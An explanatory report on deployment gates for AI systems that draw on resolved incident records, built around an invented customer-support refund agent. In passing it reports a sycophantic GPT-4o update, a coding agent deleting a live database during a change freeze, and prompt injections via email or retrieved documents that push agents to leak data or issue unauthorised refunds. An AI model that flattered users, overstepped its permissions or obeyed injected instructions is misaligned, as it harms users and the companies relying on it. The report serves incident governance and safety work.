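# Rule-based deployment gates for AI systems that consult past incidents

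## What a deployment gate decides and what past incidents add

A deployment gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines whether a developer may release a new version of an AI system, and on what conditions. A rewritten prompt, a new tool or a wider permission can change what the system does as much as a new model can. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorising AI systems, therefore applies the decision to the whole configured system: the model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting.

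Many gates use only test results. An incident-based gate also uses a record of past incidents, events in which a system caused harm or failed in a way that mattered. The most useful entries are resolved incidents, for which investigators have established the cause, the harm and the result of the remedy. A record may also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can act through software tools, and wants to let it issue refunds. The company has recorded 40 resolved incidents and grouped them by shared cause or mechanism into 12 failure classes. Six classes contain one incident each, and the other six contain the remaining 34. The version with the refund tool has passed its tests, and the company has to decide whether to release it and how much weight to give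 the 40 incidents.

The practice has no settled name. Song's *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses "release gate" and Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* (2026) uses "deployment gate". Other terms are "quality gate" and "CI gate", where CI stands for continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever code changes. Direct evidence on AI systems is thin. Srivastava states that nobody has validated R-BED empirically, and Song offers worked examples instead of controlled experiments. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports one of the few tests, in which experimenters planted faults in a system that handles support tickets. The gate rejected both a version stripped of key safety constraints and one with a subtler bias in how it routed tickets. But the experimenters chose the faults, so the test does not show how the gate would handle faults nobody thought to plant. No published system appears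 to combine incident records, release rules and tests on past cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so much of the method comes from neighbouring fields.

### The possible decisions

| Decision | What happens | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | All intended users get the new version | The agent issues refunds to any customer, within company policy |
| Restrict | The new version runs inside stated limits | The agent issues refunds up to a small cap that separate software enforces |
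| Hold for review | Nothing goes out until a named person decides or more evidence arrives | Engineers run tests that the first round left out |
| Block | Developers must fix the version and submit it again | The agent goes on answering questions and issues no refunds |
| Roll back | After release, the company returns to an earlier version or withdraws a capability | The company switches the refund tool off |

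Restriction needs the most care, because a limit on scale can be mistaken for a limit on harm. Srivastava's paper gives its own invented example of a refund agent. In 3 of 20 trials, an untrusted note among the agent's retrieved documents leads it to attempt a refund above its limit. The developers then add a check on the company's server that the model cannot influence, and no oversized refund goes through in 60 forced attempts. The agent is still approved only for a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets, because there is no evidence yet from real use that unauthorised refunds never complete. Under Srivastava's rules, the 5% limit would not be enough without the server check, because it reduces the number of customers exposed but does not prevent unauthorised refunds.

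A gate should hold a release when evidence is missing, but one that can return only "pass" or "fail" has no verdict for that case. Bhardwaj's test procedure therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there have been too few runs to tell a real decline from noise. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a gate for systems that answer from retrieved documents, likewise has a separate outcome for cases that produced no measurements. Srivastava's rule forbids the developer to deploy while a claim that bears on a serious harm remains unresolved.

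Some of the literature uses "rollback" for what the table above calls a block. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) uses it for the verdict on a build that falls far below a test threshold, for example under 70% of its target, before any user has seen it. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) uses the word the same way. In the table, rollback happens only after release.

### Where the gate sits

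A deployment gate controls the move from testing to use, usually at more than one point. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a typical sequence. Developers freeze a candidate version and test it offline. If it passes, it enters a canary release, a release to a small share of users or traffic that limits any harm and lets the developer measure it. The candidate becomes the standing version only if it meets criteria written down beforehand; otherwise the old version returns. The developer can limit a canary by share of requests, customer group, tools enabled, number of tool calls or running time. For a refund agent, limits on tools, tool calls and running time matter more than the share of requests, because a few conversations can still move a lot of money if nothing caps the payments.

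Monitoring continues after full release, and rollback depends on it. An experiment on robot software in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) suggests that the earlier gate is still needed even when rollback is fast. The experimenters deliberately damaged candidate versions at three points in training. One arm of the experiment used a gate that tested each candidate and the current version on 30 fresh trials apiece, and released the candidate only if its average score stayed within 10% of the current version's. Another arm released every candidate and restored the old version when performance in deployment fell more than 15% below its recent median. In an arm with neither protection, the damaged versions lowered the score by 14.5% on average. The gate checks a candidate before release, while the rollback rule can act only after performance in deployment has dropped.

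When an agent issues refunds, the delay costs money, and restoring last week's software does not recover what the agent has paid out. Developers can also respond to trouble without withdrawing the system entirely. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams list milder steps, such as barring certain users, limiting how often people can call the model, or removing a single feature. They note that a developer can set these steps to trigger automatically or leave them to staff.

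### False blocks and false allows

A gate errs when it allows a release that then causes an incident (a false allow) or blocks a release that would have done no harm (a false block).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a false allow. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model first seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the favourable results. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took about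 24 hours.

A false block, which stops a release that would have caused no harm, leaves much less evidence than a false approval. The release never goes out, so nobody sees that it would have been harmless. A company that looks only at its incidents will therefore tend to conclude that its gate is too loose, never that it is too strict.

Part of the trade-off is statistical, because an agent can give different results on identical inputs. A handful of runs may make a sound version look worse than the old one, or hide a real decline. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. For 50 scenarios that is 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on frontier models. Bhardwaj's paper is largely about cheaper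 ways to get the same assurance. More runs reduce both kinds of error, but only for the things the tests measure, so repeating OpenAI's 2025 tests would not have revealed sycophancy.

### Release gates, action checks and score thresholds

People often use the word "gate" for a check on each action of a running agent, but Song distinguishes this check from the release gate. While the agent runs, software outside the model sorts each of the agent's proposed actions into authorised, needing approval, or denied. A request to refund $900 against a $50 limit would fail this check, whatever the model had concluded. The release gate decides earlier whether the version with the refund tool should be running at all. The action check would miss an agent that misstates the refund policy to customers without calling any tool. An otherwise sound version can still attempt a bad refund, which the release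 gate cannot stop. A sensible release gate also requires evidence that the action check works.

An evaluation threshold is narrower than either. It is a set score on a test, and developers decide separately what to do when a model reaches it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that some frontier developers stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, performance levels are set in advance, but the final determination also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

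A gate that applies a threshold to an average score can miss a regression on an important rule. Song gives the example of an update that raises an agent's overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as the one against leaking personal data. The gate would approve this update, although the person accountable for a leak would reject it.

### What a resolved incident adds to a test score

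Srivastava breaks the expected loss from one kind of failure into three factors:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H]

P(F) is the chance that the failure occurs in a single use, P(H | F) is the chance that the failure then gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and E[S | F, H] is the average severity of that harm. As a made-up example, suppose the agent picks the wrong amount in 1 of 1,000 refund requests, a tenth of those errors get past the checks, and each error that gets past costs $200. The expected loss is then two cents per request. Srivastava presents the formula as an identity for organising evidence and warns against using it as a forecast. Most ordinary test scores bear only on the first factor, because they measure how often the model errs under test conditions.

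A resolved incident is evidence about the other two. It shows that a failure got through the safeguards as people actually ran them, and what harm it caused. This evidence matters because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, test results for frontier models are a poor guide to effects in the world, where goals are vague and systems interact with people and with one another. But incident records don't show how often failures occur, since 40 incidents could come from ten thousand conversations or ten million. Many harms also go unreported, so the record gives only a minimum count. Ziosi and colleagues list combining the two kinds of evidence in a single estimate of risk as an unsolved problem.

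An incident record can show whether a remedy worked, which scores on a new version cannot. In Srivastava's scheme, a proposed fix doesn't count until someone has verified it, and for serious harms the verifier must come from outside the team that made the fix. A later reviewer learns very little from an entry that reads only "added a spending cap", but has reason to trust the cap if the entry also records that the same failure recurred twice over the next six months and the cap stopped it both times. A record of a failed remedy is just as informative, because it rules out a safeguard the next release might have relied on.

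OpenAI went through much of this sequence in 2026. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company built new tests from those failures and added new monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI also reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved to see whether the new safeguards would catch the misbehavior.

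### Precedent or standing test

A gate can use a resolved incident as a standing test that every later release must pass, or as a precedent. With a precedent, reviewers or a rule written for the purpose check whether the conditions that caused the incident are present in the new release, and the result is weighed for or against approving it.

The standing test is the better developed of the two. After the 2025 rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of cases, including previously observed failures, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Under Song's proposal, a case joins the protected set once its incident is fixed, and developers may retire it only through a formal review, never because a new version fails it. *AgentDevel*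 (2026) compares versions case by case to find cases that used to pass and now fail, which an average can hide.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns an agent's past failure into a standing test. It records the agent's run and replays it with chosen parts live, so that new code meets the exact circumstances of the old failure. Chawla and Koul tried it on six failures in small agents that they had built themselves, with a simulated model. In one, the agent set the size of a refund from the order's identification number. All six tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired safeguards. The tests caught every alteration that let the original unsafe action through. But no test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of the 192, because each recording exercises a single input. A refund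 test of this kind therefore protects against that refund error but may well miss similar ones.

Treating a past incident as a precedent covers more situations than turning it into a standing test, but it is harder to define precisely. Suppose that in one of the company's 40 incidents, the agent opened the wrong customer's account while answering a question, and the only harm was a confusing reply. If the company then gives the agent a refund tool, the same mistake would send money to the wrong person. A standing test built from the incident would confirm that the agent now opens the right account in that one conversation, but only someone treating the incident as a precedent would notice that the mistake could now do more harm. Using precedent requires judging how similar two cases are, and two reviewers may differ. People also disagree about whether a fixed rule makes that judgement better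 or worse than a person does.

The split in the company's record affects the choice. One incident is enough to build a standing test, so the six classes with a single entry can each contribute one, just as the other classes can. They are weaker as precedents, because one incident gives almost no evidence of how often its class will recur or whether its remedy will work in slightly different circumstances. And because the agent has never issued a refund, the record may contain nothing about some of the ways refunds go wrong.

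## Keeping an incident record that a rule can read

Engineers usually describe an incident in a postmortem, a written account of what went wrong and what they did about it. A rule can only compare values in fields, so anything the company wants the rule to use needs its own field, including what a person would infer from the postmortem.

### What to record

The refund company's agent once opened the wrong customer's account while answering a question. A record of that incident might look like this, with all dates in 2026:

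| Field | Entry | Date known |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Support agent 3.2, with its model, prompt and tool versions | 3 March |
| What changed | The agent can now search for accounts by name as well as by email address | 3 March |
| How detected | Customer complaint; no alert | 19 March |
| Conditions of use | Two customers share a name; the agent can read accounts but not change them; about 4,000 name searches a month | 24 March |
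| Failure class | Wrong customer selected | 24 March |
| Remedy | Separate software refuses to open an account unless the order number also matches | 27 March |
| Severity | Low: one confusing reply, no private data shown, no money lost | 2 April |
| Whether the remedy held | Yes: logs of 12,000 name searches show three refusals and no wrong account opened | 27 June |

The company will later compare these conditions with those of a new release, so they need to be specific. An engineer can check whether two customers share a name, but "ambiguous input" is too vague to check. The severity field records only the harm that occurred. Severity is low here because version 3.2 could not move money, which a reader can learn only from the permissions entry.

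It is easy to neglect recording when each fact became known. On 20 March the company knew only that a customer had complained. Engineers found the cause on 24 March, so a rule applied on the 20th could not have used it. Anyone who later tests the gate on past cases will need these dates to see which facts were available to the rule.

Facts about an incident arrive gradually, and some never arrive, so a rule that treats a blank as "no" would classify an incident still under investigation as harmless. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template with initial, follow-up and final reports, in which the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and records "unknown" instead of "none" when a source mentions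 no safeguard.

### When an incident counts as resolved

Microsoft's internal system marks each incident as active, mitigated or resolved. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined nearly four years of these records in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Engineers on call work to tight deadlines and favour quick measures such as rollback. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the generative AI incidents they studied in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed any code. A service can therefore be running again while the fault that stopped it remains, so a gate should not treat "mitigated" as "resolved".

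Reporting forms can blur the same distinction. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's form could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped. In the wrong-account incident, the company had a fix in place on 27 March but did not know until June whether it worked.

A workable test for an incident is whether the company has evidence for the cause, has established the harm, and has seen the remedy used enough times to know whether it works. An incident can pass even if the remedy failed, as long as the record says so.

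"Enough uses" can be a number. Suppose the agent used to pick the wrong customer in 1 of every 1,000 name searches, and the fix did nothing. The chance of seeing no errors in the next n searches would be:

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

If the fix had done nothing, the chance of 3,000 searches without a failure would be about 5%, so a clean run of that length is fairly strong evidence that the fix did something. In general, the company needs a clean run about three times as long as the average number of uses per failure before the fix. The calculation assumes that the searches are much alike and that someone would notice an error. A fixed waiting period is a poor substitute, because 90 days might contain 50 searches or 50,000. The three refusals in the log are also useful, since they show that the fault occurred again and the check stopped it.

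### Why closed cases understate severity

A rule that reads only resolved incidents may miss the worst ones. A company can resolve a small billing error in a week, but a death can lead to an investigation or a lawsuit that lasts for years. The cause and the amount of harm may remain in dispute until then.

The nearest evidence on this bias comes from insurance. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) uses simulated claims, and those that take longer to settle tend to be larger. A model that learns from the early settlements would therefore tend to underestimate the later ones. This pattern partly reflects the simulation's design, but the same mechanism would apply to incidents.

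Studies of AI incidents also exclude those without a documented cause. Chen and colleagues left out active incidents because the records lacked causes and mitigation steps. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) accepted only incidents with a documented root cause. This is sensible in a study of causes, but the resulting collections may not reliably show how bad incidents get.

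*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes how insurers treat an open claim as incomplete data and use an expert's estimate of its final cost alongside the closed claims. The refund company could do the same. Suppose its 40 resolved incidents cost $150 each on average, and its lawyers expect one open lawsuit to cost $20,000. Including the lawsuit raises the average to about $630.

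An open incident should enter the record with a provisional severity so that the rule can count it against a release. It should not count in favour of a remedy, because nobody yet knows whether the remedy works. If an agent opens the wrong account again after the incident was closed, the company should reopen the old record and keep its original dates, so that a reader can see what the company believed in the meantime.

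### Internal postmortems and public collections

A company with 40 incidents of its own will want to learn from other companies' incidents too. Public collections contain thousands, but most of the material comes from journalists, who rarely learn the details a gate's rules require.

| Collection | What it holds | Size | Main gap for a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal postmortems, such as Microsoft's | Cause, mitigation steps, severity, engineers' discussions | Hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents at Microsoft | Outsiders cannot read them |
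| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms, mostly from news reports | 1,200 entries | Few technical details |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | 1,478 entries | Mixes failures with disputes |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents and hazards, from clustered news stories | 7,027 entries | Few technical details |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses, each with a quoted source | 487 records | Seldom says whether safeguards worked |

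The sizes of the three news-based collections come from *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, in which Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported response from one article per entry. The model found no response in about 2,800 of the 9,705 articles. Where it did find one, the article might report only a promise, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anyone kept it. They note that companies seldom publish engineering fixes, whereas lawsuits and fines tend to make the news. The Agent Incident Registry has a similar gap. For 390 of its 487 records, the source has no information on how the safeguards performed, and no record establishes what access the agent had to its tools.

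Developers hold much fuller data, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold anyone to account when the reports stay inside the company. Mandatory reporting has done little so far to make these reports public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's rules cover only serious incidents and do not require authorities to publish the reports. The laws in California and New York apply to a handful of frontier developers and don't require publication either.

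The public collections are also skewed. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents whatever attracts attention or fits a current debate, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases favour large, English-speaking companies. Recurrence matters a great deal to a gate, but it can be hard to see. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database has a separate category, "variant", for events that resemble an earlier incident in their causes and harms, so a company that counts only incidents could overlook these repeats.

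### How disclosure affects the share of harmful cases

The Agent Incident Registry makes one source of bias unusually easy to see by recording separately whether an event harmed anyone and how it became public. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as demonstrated only, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

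| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: the agent failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

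The 38% in the last row depends mostly on the proportion of records in each of the four groups. If security researchers published another 200 weaknesses, and the usual 1% involved harm, the overall share would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on a few prolific publishers. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved realised harm. Excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%.

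One person assigned the labels, and a second reviewed them while able to see the first person's choices, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In each test, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The registry's 92 safety failures had no attacker, and neither did the wrong-account incident, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still send a refund to the wrong person.

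### Why counts are not rates

An incident count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

Suppose the support agent handles 1 million conversations in its first year and harms 10 customers. In its second year it handles 4 million and harms 20. If the company records half the harms each year, its count rises from 5 to 10, although the risk per conversation has halved. A rule that blocks releases when the count rises would block this company's releases because the agent handled more conversations. It would also allow releases if the count fell because the company had stopped looking for incidents.

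Entries also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases. For 2025 they found 12 entries, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries combined many people's experiences into one story.

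Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested what a public database can reveal about risk over time. They chose driverless cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. They defined six phases in the life of a hazard, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They then used the same rules to assign a phase to each month, once from the AI Incident Database and once from the state's collision reports.

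The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of 85 months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database had at most four incidents in any month, while California's count reached 22 collisions in a month. Incidents reached the database 170 days late on average, but shifting the series by up to six months did not make the two match. Some of the mismatch may come from scope, since the database also includes a few crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with a human supervising.

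An incident count doesn't account for mileage. Over the four years for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles fell, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Reading the reports one at a time worked better. From the database alone, Abraham and colleagues could identify when Waymo's cars arrived in California, when its competitor Cruise expanded there and when Cruise withdrew. They demonstrated this themselves, without an independent panel, so it is weak evidence of how well other experts would do. Still, it suggests that a company might read individual cases in public collections for ideas about what to test. It should not write a rule that depends on the number of cases. For its own agent, the company can turn counts into rates, because it can log every conversation and every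 name search.

### Failures that no alert catches

Even a careful company can record only the failures that someone notices. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gathers 36 incidents from court documents, regulators, company postmortems, academic papers and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alert fired, and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the refund agent, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's answers with the real policy, and a tribunal later held the airline liable.

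The 53% is based on Bajaj's own judgement of each case. A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but had received only the definitions of the failure classes. Their agreement therefore covers only the type of failure, and not whether anyone could have detected it sooner. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator are also unlikely to be typical.

Two studies of operational records, using somewhat different definitions, suggest that automated monitoring often misses failures in AI systems. Paul and Nandy examined 150 incidents in compound AI systems, which combine components such as a model, a document search and outside tools. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing its health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to discover these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues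 found that humans reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents and 13.7% of those in other cloud services. They attribute the difference partly to monitoring tools designed for other kinds of software, and partly to the many generative AI services that were still in development or preview.

How past incidents were found affects how the company should decide whether a remedy held. If customers' complaints revealed every past incident in a class, three months without an alert is almost no evidence that the fix works. Someone has to look for new failures directly, which is why the sample record cites a check of the search logs. The rule can enforce this by not counting "no alerts" as proof of a remedy in any class where monitoring missed past failures.

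### How the choice of classes changes what a gate can see

Many possible rules depend on failure classes. For instance, a company might hold any release that touches a class with two or more incidents in the past year. Whether such a rule triggers depends on how the company divides incidents into classes.

Bajaj sorts failures into six classes according to the part of the system that failed: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Paul and Nandy use 23 modes in five categories, based on where between the components the failure began. Applied to some invented failures of the refund agent, the two schemes would probably give these results:

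| Failure | Bajaj's class | Paul and Nandy's category and mode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent quotes an old refund policy from an outdated index | Integration | Retrieval: stale index |
| A hidden instruction in a retrieved document tells the agent to pay | Integration | Retrieval: poisoned context |
| A slow payment service holds up every other request | Infrastructure | Tool: timeout cascade |
| The tests contain no requests like those that real customers make | Evaluation | No obvious place |

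Suppose the first two failures each happened once in the past year. Under Bajaj's classes they count as two integration incidents, so the rule holds the release, but under the 23 modes they fall into separate modes with one incident each, and the release goes through. The last row shows that a gate built on Paul and Nandy's scheme could miss a weakness in the tests themselves, because the scheme covers technical failures in the running system. Such a weakness let OpenAI's sycophantic update through in 2025, when no release test measured sycophancy.

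Finer classes describe mechanisms more precisely, but each has fewer incidents as evidence. The company's 40 incidents would average nearly seven per class across six classes, but fewer than two per mode across 23 modes.

Automatic sorting would make a detailed scheme less work to use, but there is little evidence that it works. Bajaj wrote a classifier that looks for keywords in an incident's description, and it matched 49 of Bajaj's 50 labels. But Bajaj had developed the keywords on those same 50 incidents, 14 of which were synthetic, and had no separate test set. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle new incidents.

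Labels can also mislead when a company borrows records from elsewhere. Bajaj uses "integration" for the connection between a model and the surrounding application. Paul and Nandy use it for mismatched data formats between components. Hoffmann uses "integration harm" for harm that results from putting a system into a particular setting, even if the system works as designed. A company that merged the three sets of records by label would treat unrelated failures as one class.

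Some schemes also mix causes with consequences. Bajaj filed invented legal citations under safety and compliance because of the legal trouble they caused, although the mechanism was a fault in the model's output. This makes the record harder for a gate to use, because the gate has to check whether the same mechanism could operate again. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a collection can use several classifications, because each is useful for a different question. The refund company could keep one field for the cause and another for the harm, along with the original description of each incident. If it later finds that "wrong customer selected" covers two different faults, it can use the descriptions to split the class.

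## Finding the past incidents that apply to a new release

The company has to compare what it knows about a new release, such as its tools, permissions and users, with the conditions that led to each past incident. It can't look up incidents by failure class because the release has not failed yet.

### Three ways to match

| Method | How it works | What it misses | Can someone reproduce the result? |
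|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Returns an incident only if the release meets every condition recorded for its failure class | Incidents that someone filed under another class or described in different detail | Yes, by hand, from the stored fields |
| Weighted match | Adds points for each listed feature that the release and the incident share, then ranks the incidents | Causes that no listed feature describes | Yes, if the company keeps the feature values and the weights |
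| Text similarity | Turns descriptions into lists of numbers and ranks incidents by how close the numbers are | Shared causes that people described in different words | Only with the same model and the same wording |

For the wrong-account incident, an exact-match rule would check whether the new version can search for accounts by name and whether any two customers share a name. The rule gives the same answer every time, but its accuracy depends on the labels. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), researchers sorted 1,331 AI incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, their agreement was 0.67 for how the system failed and 0.73 for the type of harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 253 incidents involving AI agents by root cause and other labels. Two labellers given the same instructions disagreed about 134 of them. Because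 careful readers can label the same incident differently, a rule that requires an exact match on class will sometimes miss a relevant incident.

Text similarity avoids the labels, but its high accuracy at linking reports of the same event may not carry over to a gate, which has to find a different event with the same cause. The best model in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of news reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard word-matching method. Reports of the same event tend to share names, places and details, however, and the paper warns that text similarity may overlook causal mechanisms. In *ESRO*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) raised a related objection about cloud outages. Comparing descriptions of symptoms ignores the pattern of alerts during an outage, so their system uses both.

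### What a weighted match measures

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that recommends past incidents to teams designing a new AI product. The system combines a weighted match with text similarity. Its data cover 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. GPT-4o reads each description and picks one value from a fixed list for each of eight features: technology type, model class, application domain, deployment setting, scale of operation, target users, mode of interaction and type of output.

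The system then scores how relevant incident I is to product P:

ŷ(P, I) = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × sim + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature, and 0 if they differ. The term sim measures how similar the two descriptions are. Each β is a weight that the system learns from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Of the eight features, technology type has the largest weight (1.178) and mode of interaction has the smallest (0.489). If an incident would otherwise score 0.20, a match on technology type alone raises the score to about 0.45, and a match on mode of interaction alone raises it to about 0.29.

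GPT-4o also produced the training examples. It rated 50,000 product-incident pairs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including contextual relevance and whether the application domains matched, and the system learned to predict the average rating. The second-largest weight, on application domain, therefore partly reflects how Tang and colleagues defined relevance.

Tang and colleagues compared the feature-based system with a baseline that ranks incidents by text similarity alone. For 50 products that were not in the system's training data, GPT-4o judged which method's recommendation was more relevant at each of the top five positions, without being told which method had produced which recommendation. It rated the feature-based recommendation more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For a digital wallet, for example, the feature-based system recommended an incident in which users of a chatbot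 service could see other people's private conversations, while the baseline recommended a dispute about the images used to train an image generator.

The advantage lasted as products changed. Tang and colleagues tested the same model on 150 products from the following twenty months, when autonomous agents rose from 1% to 18% of new products. GPT-4o picked the feature-based system's top recommendation as the better one for 128 of them (85.3%).

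GPT-4o extracted the features, labelled the training examples and judged the results, so these win rates measure relevance only as judged by GPT-4o. One researcher, whose work a second checked, repeated 50 of the judgements and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. That agreement makes GPT-4o's judgements more credible, but the study did not measure whether teams that saw a relevant incident then prevented a similar one.

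The eight features describe the kind of product, but they don't record what the product has permission to do or why an incident happened, and a release gate needs both. The support agent would get nearly the same values with or without the refund tool, and so nearly the same list of incidents, even though the tool is the only reason for the review.

Some of the people who tried RiskLens noticed similar gaps. Tang and colleagues asked 21 people with experience of AI to assess a product's risks before and after using the system. From their comments, the researchers added 13 features:

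- the type of harm, the failure mechanism and the safeguards present
- the cost and feasibility of a remedy
- vulnerable groups, the country and its regulations
- the types, sources and visibility of the data
- how harm spreads, and how fast

GPT-4o rated the expanded system above the baseline in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. Tang and colleagues had also changed the judging criteria, so the increase may not be due to the new features.

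A company should not simply adopt this score for a gate, because the new weights favor deployment setting over failure mechanism. A match on setting, such as both being web apps, counts for 0.839, while a match on failure mechanism counts for 0.356 and a match on safeguards for 0.206. That may be fine for suggesting ideas to a design team, but for a gate, a shared mechanism matters far more than a shared setting. The mechanism is also hard to fill in for a product that has not failed, because GPT-4o has to guess how it would fail. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, recording that a safeguard is present doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure.

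### Incidents that recur and incidents that happened once

Exact matching works best when the same problem recurs. *Incident Memory* (Agrawal and Suresh Babu, 2026) applies it to ordinary IT incidents. The system gives each incident a fingerprint based on four facts: which measurement triggered the alert, whether it went up or down, by roughly how much, and at what time of the week. It groups resolved incidents with the same fingerprint and looks for repair steps that responders often took in the same order. In the paper's example, 23 past investigations of slow payments yield a sequence of four steps: check the services that the payment system depends on, validate the data format, roll back the latest deployment, and confirm that the measurements have recovered. The system also lists steps that appear mostly in slow investigations, such as restarting the service.

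Agrawal and Suresh Babu tested the method on a public log of 24,918 incidents. The method produced 39 repair sequences, which covered 84.3% of the 6,934 incidents held back for testing. In 75.1% of the test incidents, the responders had taken every recommended step in order, and in another 9.2% they had taken a substantial part of the sequence. These figures show that repairs follow recurring patterns, but not that the recommendations would have made repairs faster or better.

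The method is weak on rare incidents. It offers no guidance for a fingerprint with fewer than three past examples, and coverage reaches about half only after roughly ten examples. The paper's main text attributes about half of the uncovered incidents to rare fingerprints and the rest to incidents with several causes, but the appendix attributes most to rare fingerprints. If the refund company treated each failure class as a fingerprint, it would get no guidance for the six classes with a single incident. The other six average fewer than six incidents each, so their guidance would be patchy.

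Withholding advice makes sense when the question is which repair usually works. But a gate can use a single incident to check whether the same failure could happen again, because that depends on the conditions, not on how often they have caused it before.

### From resemblance to a shared cause

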